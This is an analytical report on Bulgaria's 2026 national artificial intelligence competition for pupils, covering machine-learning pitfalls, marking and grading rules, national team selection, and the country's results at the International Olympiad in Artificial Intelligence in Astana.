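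### Common mistakes

Several common mistakes produce recognisable patterns in the scores. The table gives invented accuracies for one classification task. The last column shows the score on the jury's test data, which contestants may not see until the contest is over.

| What happened | Training data | Held-out data | Jury's test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| The model is too simple | 62% | 61% | 61% |
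| Overfitting | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| Test information leaked into training | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Too much tuning on the same held-out data | 88% | 85% | 80% |

Memorising the training examples, as the film-review model could do, is called overfitting. It is the easiest mistake to notice because the student can see both scores that reveal it. During training, the error on the training data keeps falling, while the error on the held-out data falls at first and then begins to rise. The simplest remedy is to keep the copy of the model from just before the rise. A smaller network or more varied training examples can also help. A model that does badly on both sets has the opposite problem and needs more capacity, better inputs or longer training.

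Leakage is more dangerous because it inflates the held-out score. It happens when a model trains on information it won't have for new cases. The same film review might appear in both the training and held-out data. Or a hospital might number its patients so that everyone with a certain illness has a number above 5,000, and the model learns to predict the illness from the number instead of the scan.

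A less obvious leak occurs when a student uses all the data to choose the model's inputs and only then splits it. Suppose there are 100 examples whose labels come from coin tosses, and 5,000 columns of random numbers. By chance, some of the columns will match the labels fairly well. If the student picks the best 20 columns using all 100 examples, a model trained on 80 of the examples will seem to predict the labels of the other 20, even though those labels are random. The student can avoid this by splitting the data first and choosing the columns from the training part alone.

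When a first attempt scores 97% on a problem that looks hard, the student should be suspicious. A student can quickly check which input the model relies on most and whether that input could plausibly contain the answer. The regulations don't mention a live scoreboard for the final, so a finalist might have had no other warning. In Beijing, contestants could see scores on the contest platform.

Tuning too often on the same held-out data produces a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose a student tests 20 versions of a model on the same 200 held-out examples, and every version would get 80% of new cases right. Chance shifts each result by about 2.8 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200)). If the results varied independently, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average, and the student would wrongly believe the model had improved by five points. In practice, the versions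 make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller. With 2,000 held-out examples, it would be less than two points even if the results varied independently.

In *radar human detection erasenet*, the model's best score on held-out data was 0.973, but the same version scored 0.939 on the test data. The model made 30 passes through the training data, and picking the version with the best held-out score would make that score somewhat too high, which may explain the gap. The test cases may also have been harder, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Students can guard against an inflated score by setting aside a second group of examples and using it only once, at the end. That leaves less data for training, so it makes more sense with 10,000 examples than with 300.

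A model can also be good but too slow. In Pixel Efficiency, the last of the Beijing tasks, contestants had to find a small rectangle in each photograph of an animal from which a supplied model could still recognise the animal. The rectangle could cover at most 6.25% of the picture, and the program had to process 700 photographs in less than eight minutes, according to *IOAI 2025 Day 2* (2025) in an IOAI solution repository. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest permitted square measures 56 by 56 and has 28,561 possible positions. Checking every position in all 700 photographs would mean testing about 20 million squares, or more than 41,000 a second.

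If the computer can check 1,000 squares a second (an invented speed), a contestant's program has time for about 685 per photograph. Moving the square eight pixels at a time gives 484 positions, and searching all the photographs takes under six minutes. Moving it four pixels at a time gives 1,849 positions and takes almost 22 minutes. A better program would start with a coarse search, stop as soon as the model recognised the animal, and search more finely only in the photographs where the coarse search failed. Students can find out early whether their program is too slow by timing it on ten photographs and multiplying by 70. If ten take 12 seconds, all 700 will take 14 minutes, and the program needs to be nearly twice as fast.

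## Marking, results and awards

Each of the three tasks in the Plovdiv final is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum total of 300. Under the regulations of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, two people mark each task independently. If their marks differ by 10 points or less, the student gets the average. If the marks differ by more, a third person marks the work, and that mark replaces the other two.

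Marks of 62 and 70 give a final mark of 66, while work marked 62 and 75 goes to the third marker. The third mark doesn't have to fall between the first two, so the student could end up with 58 or 80.

The 10-point limit applies to each task separately. If one marker gives a student 70 on every task and the other gives 80, their totals differ by 30 points, but the student gets 225. If another student's markers agree on two tasks and differ by 11 points on the last one, that work goes to a third marker.

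### How much the extra markers help

Suppose a marker's error on a task has a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two marks in three fall within 5 points of what the work deserves. Averaging the marks of two such markers reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 points. Over three tasks, the standard deviation of the error in a student's total is about 6 points with two markers and nearly 9 with one.

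With errors of that size, about one piece of work in six would need a third marker. A full final of 120 students produces 360 pieces of work, so the jury would give 720 first and second marks and nearly 60 third marks. At ten minutes each, that is about 130 hours of marking. The regulations let the National Commission decide the size of the jury, and they set no deadline for the results.

The third marker doesn't always make the result more accurate. Two careful markers can disagree widely because one was a little generous and the other a little harsh, but their average is still a good estimate. Replacing that average with the third mark would increase the typical error from 3.5 points to 5. The rule works better when one of the first two markers has made a serious mistake, such as overlooking a file, because the third mark will usually be close to the correct one.

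Taking the middle of the three marks would handle both cases well. If the first two marks are 62 and 75 and the third is 64, the student gets 64 under either rule. If the third mark is 90, the student gets 90 under the present rule but would get 75 if the middle mark counted.

### People or programs as markers

The regulations require human markers but don't specify what they should assess. The commission could have given points for the program's results on test data, the code, a written explanation or some mixture of these. The regulations also include a rule for disagreements between markers, which would be unnecessary if all the points came from a metric such as F1, because both markers would record the same number. The rule may mean that the commission wanted markers to use their judgement, or it may be standard wording for school contests. The regulations call the entries "written work",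 although they were programs.

In Beijing, the IOAI scored tasks such as Radar and Chicken Counting with a formula. This suits machine learning, where the aim is to get good answers on new cases, and a formula measures that. A formula also scores every entry by the same standard and takes only seconds.

A formula still needs a scale that turns the metric into points. The organisers might give 0 points for matching the accuracy of a very simple model and 100 for matching that of their own best solution. If those accuracies are 60% and 90%, a student whose model reaches 81% gets 70 points, because 81% is 70% of the way from 60% to 90%.

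On this scale, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 3.3 points. With 500 test images, luck in the choice of images shifts an accuracy of 81% by about 1.8 percentage points, or nearly 6 points on the task, slightly more than the error of the human marker imagined above. Some of this luck cancels out because everyone's program faces the same images. The organisers can easily reduce the error to below 2 points by using 5,000 images, whereas the same improvement in human marking would require about ten times as many markers.

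The best argument for human markers is that they can recognise good work that fails for a trivial reason. A student may build an excellent model and then save its answers in the wrong order. That entry would score almost nothing under a formula, but a person reading the code could see the mistake and give partial credit.

A human marker could also catch some kinds of cheating. If a task has 200 test photographs, a student who spends five seconds on each could label them all by eye in under 17 minutes and score very well without using a model. A marker who read the code would notice, although the organisers could get the same protection by running each program on photographs the students had never received.

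Human markers can also make errors, such as preferring tidy code and a fashionable method to a clumsy program that gives better answers. Anonymity is also harder to keep when people do the marking. Even without a student's name on the file, a notebook can contain a user name or a folder name, and a marker who has taught a student may recognise how that student writes comments.

A formula should decide most of the points in a contest that chooses an Olympiad team, because the team will face the same kind of scoring abroad. Human markers would be most useful for checking entries that crash or score suspiciously well, and perhaps for marking a short explanation worth 10 or 20 points, which would suit the two-marker rule well.

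### No appeals

Finalists cannot appeal against their marks. The regulations also rule out any change to the marks and, read strictly, would prevent the jury from correcting a simple error in adding them up. The regulations don't mention appeals against the results of the online round.

Double marking catches many mistakes made by one marker, but it doesn't catch errors in a shared answer key or in entering the final mark. Students are often the most likely to notice these errors, yet the regulations give them no right to see their marked work.

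Other contests allow appeals without much delay. In *Preliminary results of the final stage* (2026), the organisers of another school contest gave finalists until 24 April to request their work from the jury and until 27 April to appeal. They planned to decide on diplomas only after resolving the appeals.

The reasons for making marks final mainly support limiting appeals rather than ruling them out. Appeals add to the jury's work and tend to favour students with confident parents or experienced teachers. A student who argues over every point may also gain a few that a more modest student with the same answers never asks for. But the Plovdiv final took place five months before the Olympiad, so the commission could have allowed three days for students to report factual errors, such as a missing file or a wrong total, without reopening questions of judgement.

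### How the commission sets the grades

Bulgarian school grades run from 2 (fail) to 6 (excellent). The commission grades finalists against the average of the three highest totals in the final. A student needs at least 90% of that average for a 6.00, 85% for a 5.75 and 75% for a 5.50, all of which are in the excellent range. The regulations provide no grade for finalists below 75%.

If the top three students score 270, 252 and 240 points, their average is 254, so a grade of 6.00 requires 228.6 points, a 5.75 requires 215.9 and a 5.50 requires 190.5. The table compares this case with three others, all invented.

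| Top three totals | Average | Needed for 6.00 | Needed for 5.75 | Needed for 5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270, 252, 240 | 254 | 228.6 | 215.9 | 190.5 |
| 300, 252, 240 | 264 | 237.6 | 224.4 | 198.0 |
| 300, 200, 190 | 230 | 207.0 | 195.5 | 172.5 |
| 120, 110, 100 | 110 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 82.5 |

In the second case, the winner has a perfect score and nothing else has changed. The extra 30 points raise the average by 10 and the score needed for a 6.00 by 9. A student with 230 points gets a 6.00 in the first case but a 5.75 in the second.

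In the third case, the winner is so far ahead that the runner-up gets only a 5.75 and the third-placed student a 5.50, which leaves a single laureate. If the winner had not competed and a fourth student had scored 180, the average would have been 190, and the other three would all have received a 6.00.

This matters more when the winner is far ahead. In the 2024 German-language olympiad, the three best eighth-graders had 97.5, 96.5 and 95 points, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. The winner was only about a point above the average of the three, so such a rule would have worked well. Large gaps are more likely in a new subject that few schools teach, because a few students may have trained models for years while others started a few months before the final.

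A relative scale adjusts to the difficulty of the tasks. In the last row of the table, nobody gets even half the points, but 99 out of 300 is enough for a 6.00. With a fixed bar of 270, there would have been no laureates. The commission had no earlier finals to learn from and could easily have misjudged the difficulty, so a relative scale was a sensible choice for the first year.

The commission could have kept that advantage and removed most of the winner's influence by using the second-highest total instead of the average. The threshold for a 6.00 would then be 226.8 in the first two cases and 180 in the third, where all of the top three would reach it.

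The grades are also more precise than the marking. In the first case, a 5.75 covers a range of less than 13 points. If the marking error in a total is about 6 points, a student whose work belongs in the middle of that range would get a different grade about three times in ten.

The scale would complicate appeals too. If one of the top three gained 10 points on appeal, the score needed for a 6.00 would rise by 3 points, and someone else could lose the title. The commission would therefore have to settle every appeal before giving any grades.

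### What the awards are worth

A student in any grade who scores 6.00 becomes a laureate of a national competition. The ministry issues the certificate only in the year the student finishes school, so a ninth-grader who earned the title in 2026 would normally receive the certificate in 2029.

The laureate title is mainly useful for university admission. In an undated report on the national financial literacy competition, Az-buki explains that a laureate's certificate gives entry to certain degree courses without an entrance exam. When pupils of a technology school attached to the Technical University – Sofia took all the top places in another national contest, the university announced that it would admit every award winner without competition. Neither example shows which courses accept the title in artificial intelligence. Some universities' lists of recognised contests may predate this one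 and omit it, so laureates need to check with each faculty.

Twelfth-graders with a 5.75 or a 5.50 get an official ministry note to use in university applications. Younger students with these grades do not and would have to compete again in a later year, so the cutoff between 5.75 and 6.00 matters most to them. Under the first set of totals in the table, a ninth-grader with 229 points would hold a title that lasts until university, while one with 228 would have nothing to submit with an application.

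The commission also splits the overall ranking into five lists, one per grade, and the ministry gives the top three students on each list a certificate for excellent performance. That makes 15 certificates, or more if students tie. These certificates require no minimum score, so an eighth-grader could earn one with a total too low for even a mark of 5.50. A twelfth-grader could become a laureate but receive no certificate if three other twelfth-graders scored higher. The jury may award additional prizes, but the regulations do not guarantee prize money.

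A student who finishes first, second or third in the final may receive a state scholarship if that year's programme for gifted children lists the contest and the student meets the government's scholarship rules. It is unclear whether the 2026 programme lists the artificial intelligence competition. The ministry has approved the contest, but the regulations treat inclusion in the programme as a separate condition.

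The financial literacy competition gives some idea of the amount. Az-buki reported that its prizewinners in grades 8 to 12 would receive 135 leva (about €69) a month for a year, or about €830 in all. The sum may have changed since. It would help pay for a course or a used computer, but it is much less valuable than a university place.

Far fewer students are likely to get a scholarship through the new contest than through the financial literacy competition, which ranks each grade separately. Az-buki names 18 students at the top of the five upper grades in that competition, including six ninth-graders who tied on full marks. The artificial intelligence competition has one overall ranking, and the regulations base national distinctions on it. If "first, second or third" refers to that ranking, there would normally be only three scholarships, and most would probably go to older students. The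 regulations could also mean the top three in each grade, which would allow 15.

### The first winners

Searches turn up neither a list of the first winners, with their schools, scores and grades, nor the number of laureates. The ministry may well have published a list, because the new contest's regulations provide for public results and the ministry's record of the 2024 German-language olympiad gives each prizewinner's full name, school, town, region and points.

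The totals alone would be enough to work out every grade and the number of laureates. There must have been at least one laureate if the jury followed the rules, because the winner's total can't be lower than the average of the top three. In the financial literacy competition, the organisers proposed six laureates from more than 240 finalists, three in grade 11 and three in grade 12. The new contest could produce more than six from half as many finalists if the leading scores were close, or only one if a single student was far ahead.

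## Choosing the eight students of the national team

Each country may enter up to two teams of four students in the IOAI, according to DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026), so Bulgaria's national team has eight places. After the final in Plovdiv, the 16 or more students on the extended national team train together and take two more tests, whose scores decide who goes to the Olympiad.

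### From the final to the minister's order

Under the regulations of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, a tie for 16th place can enlarge the extended team. For example, if the students ranked 16th to 18th in the final all have 162 points, the team has 18 members.

The extended team trains for up to 15 days with teachers chosen by the National Commission. The commission also approves the training programme, which must suit the IOAI format. The two selection tests take place during this training and are open only to members of the extended team, so a medallist from an earlier year who did badly in Plovdiv cannot qualify for the national team.

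The commission adds up each student's scores in the two tests, and the eight students with the highest sums form the national team. If two students tie for eighth place, the one with the better result in the final joins the team. The team then trains for up to 10 more days. The commission picks the team's leaders from the people who trained the students, and the minister approves the students and the leaders by order.

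The regulations name Abu Dhabi as the host city, but the IOAI moved to Astana and kept the same dates, 2–8 August 2026. The commission's deadline for proposing the team was 15 working days earlier, around 13 July. That left 19 weeks after the final, enough to avoid the school-leaving exams that twelfth-graders take in May. The regulations limit the training to 15 days but set no minimum length, dates or place, so it could be two weeks in one place or five Saturdays online.

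The rules for the selection tests are also much less detailed than those for the final. The regulations don't specify how long the tests last, how many tasks they contain, who marks them or whether the entries are anonymous. It would be hard to keep entries anonymous if the students' own trainers marked them, which is another reason to score the programs with a formula.

Adding the two scores can also give one test far more influence than the other. Suppose everyone scores between 270 and 290 in an easy first test, while scores in the second range from 120 to 250. The first test can separate two students by at most 20 points and the second by as much as 130, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the second. The commission could prevent this by rescaling the scores so that both tests have the same average and spread.

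### When a student withdraws

A student may turn down a place on the extended team, the training or a place on the national team. To do so, the student and a parent or guardian fill in a declaration and send it to the commission's chair within three days of the reason arising. If the student leaves the extended team, the next student in the ranking from the final takes the place. If the student leaves the national team, the next student in the ranking from the selection tests takes the place, normally the one who came ninth.

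Some students may withdraw, because the strongest may qualify for several national teams. One Bulgarian student won gold medals at both the mathematics and the informatics olympiads in 2026, according to *Българчета спечелиха 103 медала по науки тази година* (2026), an article in the national daily Сега. A student preparing for two other olympiads may not have 15 days for a third.

The regulations don't cover a student withdrawing between the two selection tests. The student ranked 17th in the final would then join with only one test score, while everyone else would have two. The regulations also have no rule for a student who is ill on the day of a test, and a student with a missing score would almost certainly not make the team. A spare test would solve both problems.

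If a team member withdrew in late July, the student in ninth place would be a replacement who had missed the national team's training. The commission could reduce this problem by inviting the students in ninth and tenth place to train with the team, although the regulations don't provide for reserves.

### An example with invented scores

The table covers ten members of an extended team. Each selection test is worth 300 points, like the final. The other six students each scored below 340 points in the two tests combined.

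| Place in the final | Final | Test 1 | Test 2 | Sum of the two tests | On the team? | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 270 | 245 | 130 | 375 | No | 645 |
| 2nd | 252 | 236 | 244 | 480 | Yes | 732 |
| 3rd | 240 | 188 | 207 | 395 | Yes | 635 |
| 4th | 228 | 225 | 214 | 439 | Yes | 667 |
| 6th | 214 | 202 | 226 | 428 | Yes | 642 |
| 7th | 207 | 219 | 190 | 409 | Yes | 616 |
| 9th | 196 | 198 | 182 | 380 | Yes, on the tie-break | 576 |
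| 11th | 184 | 171 | 209 | 380 | No | 564 |
| 12th | 181 | 210 | 206 | 416 | Yes | 597 |
| 16th | 162 | 216 | 231 | 447 | Yes | 609 |

The winner of the final also got the best score in the first test. In the second test, a training run failed and the winner scored 130 points. The total of 375 points put the winner in tenth place. With five more points, the winner would have tied for eighth, won any tie-break and made the team.

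Seven students have clearly qualified. The students who came 9th and 11th in Plovdiv are tied for the eighth place on the team with a sum of 380 points, and the one who came 9th takes it because they scored 196 points in the final and the other scored 184. The student who only just got onto the extended team, in 16th place, qualifies with the second-highest sum.

If the commission added up all three results, the winner of the final would come third, and the student who came ninth in Plovdiv would lose the last place on the team. The other seven members would be the same.

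### Whether the final should count

The final in Plovdiv decides which 16 students can compete for a place on the team. After that, its results matter only if there is a tie for eighth place, which should be uncommon with 600 points available.

The main reason to add up all the results is that any single exam is partly luck. A student may meet an unfamiliar type of problem, sleep badly or lose an hour to a bug. If luck shifts each score by a standard deviation of 25 points, and one student is really 20 points better than another, the weaker student would come out ahead about 29% of the time after one exam, 21% after two and 16% after three. The commission already has six hours of evidence from the final but does not use it.

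The final measures what students could do at the beginning of March, but the Olympiad is in August. In the months between, a student whose school doesn't teach machine learning may improve much more, especially with good training, than one who could already train neural networks. New tests can measure that difference if they are held late enough. The regulations don't set their dates, and a test on the second day of training would mostly measure what students knew before they arrived.

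New tests also reduce the advantage of students whose families can pay for private preparation. IOAI states that it runs no paid training camps outside its official programme and that attending an independent camp does not affect a student's selection. A good camp could still raise a student's scores in Plovdiv, but official training before the selection tests gives everyone on the extended team some of the same practice.

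Starting again from zero also gives the winner of the final a reason to keep working during the training. It means that a marking error in Plovdiv, which finalists can't appeal, doesn't put anyone who still makes the top 16 at a lasting disadvantage.

Counting the final at half weight would keep most of these advantages, and there is also a statistical argument for it. Suppose students' improvement between March and the tests has a standard deviation of 25 points, the same as the luck in a test score. As a measure of a student's present ability, a new test then has an error variance of 25², or 625, while the final has 25² + 25², or 1,250. The best weights are inversely proportional to these variances, so the final should count half as much as a new test. If improvement varied more, the final should count for less.

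In the example, half weight would give the winner 375 + 135 = 510 points and 7th place, while the student who came 9th in the final would have 478 and miss the team. A student with three good results out of four attempts would be a better choice for Bulgaria than the winner, who has two out of three, but the student in 9th place has never scored 200, so the winner seems the better choice here.

### The students and their leaders

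Focus, a Bulgarian news agency, named five members of the 2026 team in a report on 8 August. Martin Nedev, Aleksandar Slavov and Presiyan Georgiev attended mathematics schools in Haskovo, Ruse and Sofia, respectively. Mario Petkov and Kaloyan Ivanov attended vocational schools in Pleven and Burgas, respectively. Slavov was in grade 10 and the other four were in grade 12.

Focus listed only the students who had won a medal or an honourable mention, so there may have been three more students. Their names, the rest of the extended team, the training location and the 2026 leaders do not seem to be public.

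The five named students came from five cities, and only one was from the capital. None attended the mathematics school in Plovdiv, which slightly eases concern about favouritism towards its pupils, but any of the three unnamed students could have been from that school.

Az-buki reports that the commission's chair, Yoan Salambashev, led Bulgaria's teams in 2024 together with Radostin Cholakov. The regulations require only that leaders have helped to train the students, so Salambashev could lead the team again. The same person could therefore help to write the selection tests, mark them, propose the team and travel with it. One advantage is that the leaders know both the students and the Olympiad well. But a student who narrowly missed the team would have more reason to trust the result if someone from outside the training had marked the tests.

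At least four members of the team were in their last year of school, so Bulgaria will need at least four new members in 2027. The extended team should help, because half of its members train for the Olympiad without going, and the younger of these can try again.

### How other countries choose

Ukraine used a much shorter selection process in 2025. The best four participants in its national final on 3 May went straight into the team, according to uoi.ua's *The AI olympiad team 2025* (2025). With this method, everyone knows the result at once and the students have three months to prepare together, but one bad day can keep a very good student out.

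Suppose, using the invented scores, that eighth place in Plovdiv took 201 points and a student's ability was worth 228, enough for fourth place in the table. If luck had a standard deviation of 25 points, this student would score below 201, and so miss a team of eight chosen straight from the final, about one time in seven. The student would score below 162, the score for 16th place, less than 1% of the time. Admitting twice as many students as the team needs therefore protects the best ones quite well against bad luck in Plovdiv, but less well in the selection tests, where there is no such margin.

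DKNews.kz reported that Kazakhstan held an online round and then invited the 40 best students to Astana for two days of practical tasks. Two days give a fairer result than one, although a student who is ill will probably do badly on both. The two stages resemble Bulgaria's, but Kazakhstan's final had a third as many places. A small final is cheaper and easier to supervise, and it puts more weight on the online round. This design suits students who are already well prepared, and Kazakhstan has an organised system for training them. Kaspi.kz, a large technology company, helps to train the national team, according to Время's *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026* (2026).

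Poland has a remote stage, a regional stage and a final. In 2026, the regional stage brought 138 contestants to universities in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław, according to the University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. It ran from 9:00 to 16:00 on 14 and 15 March, so students had up to 14 hours of supervised work before the final. This format rewards consistent performance and lets students compete fairly close to home, but it needs four universities with enough computers and staff.

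Poland has nearly six times Bulgaria's population but admitted only slightly more students to its regional stage than Bulgaria admitted to its final. So a Bulgarian student had a relatively good chance of getting into a supervised round, but then had only six hours to reach the top 16.

Romania's competition has county, national and team-selection stages. According to HRIA, the top participants in the April 2026 national stage moved on to national training teams. Students were ranked by grade, so younger students had their own prizes, and organizers could then use the separate selection stage to compare all the candidates for the Olympiad. It is unclear whether each grade had its own places on the training teams.

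| Country | Stages | Known numbers of students | Supervised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, 2026 | Online round, final, two selection tests | Up to 120 in the final, then 16 or more | Six hours in the final, plus two tests of unspecified length |
| Kazakhstan, 2026 | Online round, final in Astana | 40 in Astana | Two days |
| Poland, 2026 | Remote stage, regional stage, final | 138 in the regional stage | Two days in the regional stage, plus the final |
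| Romania, 2026 | County stage, national stage, team selection | Not available | County stage, a national event lasting four days, then team selection |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Earlier stages, then a final | Four chosen from the final | One day for the final |

First-round entry figures are not readily available for any of these countries, so the share of entrants removed at each stage cannot be calculated. The results also don't show which selection method is best. All eight Kazakh students won medals in Astana, and so did all eight Poles, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026), although the two countries had chosen them quite differently.

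How long the training lasts and how many students receive it may matter as much as the tests. Russia invited 60 students to a training camp after a preliminary stage with 164 candidates from 17 countries, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026). One of Russia's gold medallists told the news site Vesti that leading universities had prepared the team for two months. Bulgaria's regulations allow at most 25 days of training, and only eight students get the last ten.

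Bulgaria probably can't afford a camp for 60, but it could add four places to the first 15 days of training for the best students in grades 8 to 10 who missed the top 16. These four wouldn't need to take the selection tests. For the price of four more beds and meals, the commission would have a few more trained candidates when the twelfth-graders leave.

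## The International Olympiad of 2026 and Bulgaria's part in it

The students in the Plovdiv final were competing for a trip to Abu Dhabi. Three weeks later, on 21 March, IOAI (2026) announced that it was moving the Olympiad to Astana, Kazakhstan, because of recent developments in the Middle East. It gave no details, but the US-Israeli war on Iran had begun on 28 February, the day the Plovdiv final was due to start. The IOAI made the decision with its Abu Dhabi host, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Elena Marinova, one of the Olympiad's Bulgarian founders and the chair of its board, wrote that moving early was the responsible choice, even though the region might soon be stable again.

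The IOAI said it chose Astana for its safety, ease of travel, government support and experienced local organisers. The new host, the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, had recently held the international chemistry and biology olympiads and the world finals of a university programming contest. It could also keep the original dates, 2–8 August, so Bulgaria's National Commission didn't have to change its timetable for choosing the team.

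### Six problems and a robot contest

The main contest has two individual rounds, and only these count towards medals. According to the IOAI's programme, they took place in Astana on 4 and 6 August, from 9:00 to 15:00. The problems covered machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and multimodal processing, which combines different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

Before travelling, contestants had a month to work through three practice tasks that did not count towards the result. The first round built on the themes of these tasks, and the second had three new problems, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026).

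One practice task was a version of Twenty Questions. Contestants had to identify a hidden animal from about 1,400 possibilities with at most 15 yes-or-no questions. If every question split the remaining animals in half, 11 questions would be enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Real questions rarely split them so evenly. If each answer left 60% of the animals, 15 questions would just be enough (1,400 × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.7). If each left 70%, about seven animals would remain after 15 questions. A good program therefore estimates how evenly each question would divide the remaining animals.

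In another practice task, students trained a model to guide a delivery robot around obstacles to a package and then to the right destination. The best move from a given spot depends on whether the robot already has the package, so the model needs that information as well as the robot's position. A common method for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different moves and gets points for good outcomes instead of learning from labelled answers. This method isn't among the five areas listed in the Bulgarian regulations, although that list is open-ended.

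Students also programmed robots in the Team Challenge. All the teams first spent five hours writing programs for a simulated robot. The ten best then went to Alem.ai, an AI centre in Astana, to adapt their programs to real robots for a live final on 7 August. A program that works in a simulation can easily fail on a real robot, because wheels slip and distances estimated from camera images can be wrong.

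Each individual round had three practical tasks, a six-hour limit and Python as the main language, much like the final in Plovdiv as the regulations describe it. The biggest difference was that there was a second round, which gave students who had a bad first day a chance to recover. The Olympiad also had practice tasks and a team contest, which the Plovdiv regulations do not include.

Team leaders in Astana had from 5:00 to 8:00 on the morning of each round to translate the tasks, which reduced the language barrier. The organisers then quarantined the leaders until half an hour after the round started, presumably to stop them from passing on information about the tasks.

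Unlike the finalists in Plovdiv, contestants in Astana could challenge their marks. They had 28 hours to do so after the first round and eight after the second. Under the IOAI's 2025 appeals procedure, only team leaders could submit appeals, which probably discouraged hopeless ones.

In the parallel contest, AI systems competed remotely. They had to write and submit their own programs, and people could only start or restart the systems. The organisers planned to give the best systems official medals, according to IOAI's *AI Model Track*.

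### The medals and the number of contestants

The 466 contestants, from 108 countries and territories, won 220 medals (37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze), according to AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026), a press release about the Philippine team. By these figures, 47% of contestants won a medal and 8% won gold.

The IOAI's own figures date from the close of registration, when it had more than 120 teams from 103 countries and territories and expected about 500 students (IOAI, 2026). Each team has up to four students, so 120 teams would have at most 480 members, and 466 is a believable final figure.

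Other sources give different counts. TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Türkiye's research council, gives 473 students from 108 countries. Radio Moldova's *Moldovan students win three medals at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2026) gives 435 students from 131 countries. The 131 probably includes every country the IOAI had accredited, whether or not it sent a team. Some reports mention about 500 participants, but at least one, by DKNews.kz, includes mentors and jury members.

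The chance of a medal was probably closer to 50% for eligible students. In Beijing, 310 students attended, but only 284 were in the individual contest, and exactly half of those won medals. The other 26 may have taken part in GAITE, an easier contest with separate prizes for countries that have little experience of olympiads. The 220 medals in Astana would be half of 440, which is also 26 fewer than the total number of contestants there.

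Four countries won 16 of the 37 gold medals. Russia won seven, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), and Poland won four, according to Polskie Radio. Romania won three and Kazakhstan two.

### Bulgaria's results

Bulgaria won one silver and two bronze medals. Focus reported these results for the five students it named:

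| Student | Grade | Town or city of school | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Nedev | 12 | Haskovo | Silver |
| Mario Petkov | 12 | Pleven | Bronze |
| Presiyan Georgiev | 12 | Sofia | Bronze |
| Kaloyan Ivanov | 12 | Burgas | Honourable mention |
| Aleksandar Slavov | 10 | Ruse | Honourable mention |

The Olympiad awards medals by total score, so, barring ties, Nedev must have finished between 38th and 110th, and Petkov and Georgiev between 111th and 220th. In 2025, students who missed a medal received an honourable mention if they finished in the top half on one of the two days. If the same rule applied in Astana, Ivanov and Slavov each finished in the top half on one day.

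Published reports don't appear to include the Bulgarians' scores, the results of any other team members or the Bulgarian teams' places in the robot contest. Bulgaria probably sent a full team of eight, in which case 38% of them won medals, compared with 47% of all contestants. If it sent only the five named in the table, 60% won medals.

The result was also modest by the standards of Bulgaria's other science teams. The artificial intelligence team won three medals, none of them gold, while the astronomy team won five, including two golds. Bulgarian teams won 40 medals at the nine major international olympiads in 2026, five of them gold, according to Сега. The newspaper doesn't list the nine olympiads, so the total may not include the three medals for artificial intelligence.

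### Bulgaria and other countries

Belarus and Kyrgyzstan have populations fairly close to Bulgaria's, while those of Moldova and Armenia are smaller. Romania has about three times as many people as Bulgaria, but it is a neighbour and can enter no more students.

| Country | Population, millions (approximate) | Students in Astana | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 6.4 | Probably 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
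| Belarus | 9 | At least 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 7 | At least 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Armenia | 3 | At least 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Moldova | 2.4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Romania | 19 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Bulgaria won more medals than Belarus, which was competing for the first time, according to the Belarusian Ministry of Education's *Flawless debut* (2026). It also won more than Kyrgyzstan, but one of the two Kyrgyz medals was gold, the national news agency Кабар reported in *Кыргызстандык окуучулар ЖИ боюнча эл аралык олимпиадада 2 медаль жеңди* (2026).

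Countries with two teams have an advantage in medal totals. The 103 registered countries and territories had just over 120 teams between them, so most sent only one. Moldova won the same medals as Bulgaria with three students, all from one school in Durlești, on the edge of Chisinau. In a country that small, one good school or teacher can decide the result.

*Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Romania's eight medals put it fourth overall, even though the country spends less than 1% of its national income on research. A larger population gives a country more students to choose from but doesn't guarantee medals. Türkiye has about 13 times as many people as Bulgaria and won three silvers.

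Armenia won only two bronze medals, but the Armenian news site PAN.am reported that the country's students came fifth in the team standings. These standings are almost certainly from the contest in which teams program robots, rather than the medal table, because Kazakhstan won eight medals and came only sixth in that table, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026).

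### Luck, a larger field and training

Bulgaria won three bronze medals in Beijing under the old selection method. In Astana it won a silver in place of one of the bronzes, but crediting the National Competition with that improvement would be a mistake.

Many more students competed in Astana than in Beijing a year earlier. Silver medals went down to about 110th place in Astana, while the same proportions of gold, silver and bronze would have put the silver cutoff in Beijing at about 71st. If most of the additional contestants were weak, a student good enough for bronze in Beijing could have won silver in Astana. But not all of them were weak, since 11 of the 18 countries competing for the first time won at least one silver medal, according to AlphaGalileo.

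Luck matters even more with so few students. Suppose Bulgaria sent eight students of average strength for the Olympiad, each with about a one in two chance of a medal. They would win four medals on average, but three or fewer in about two years out of five. Bulgaria's three medals are therefore consistent with an average team.

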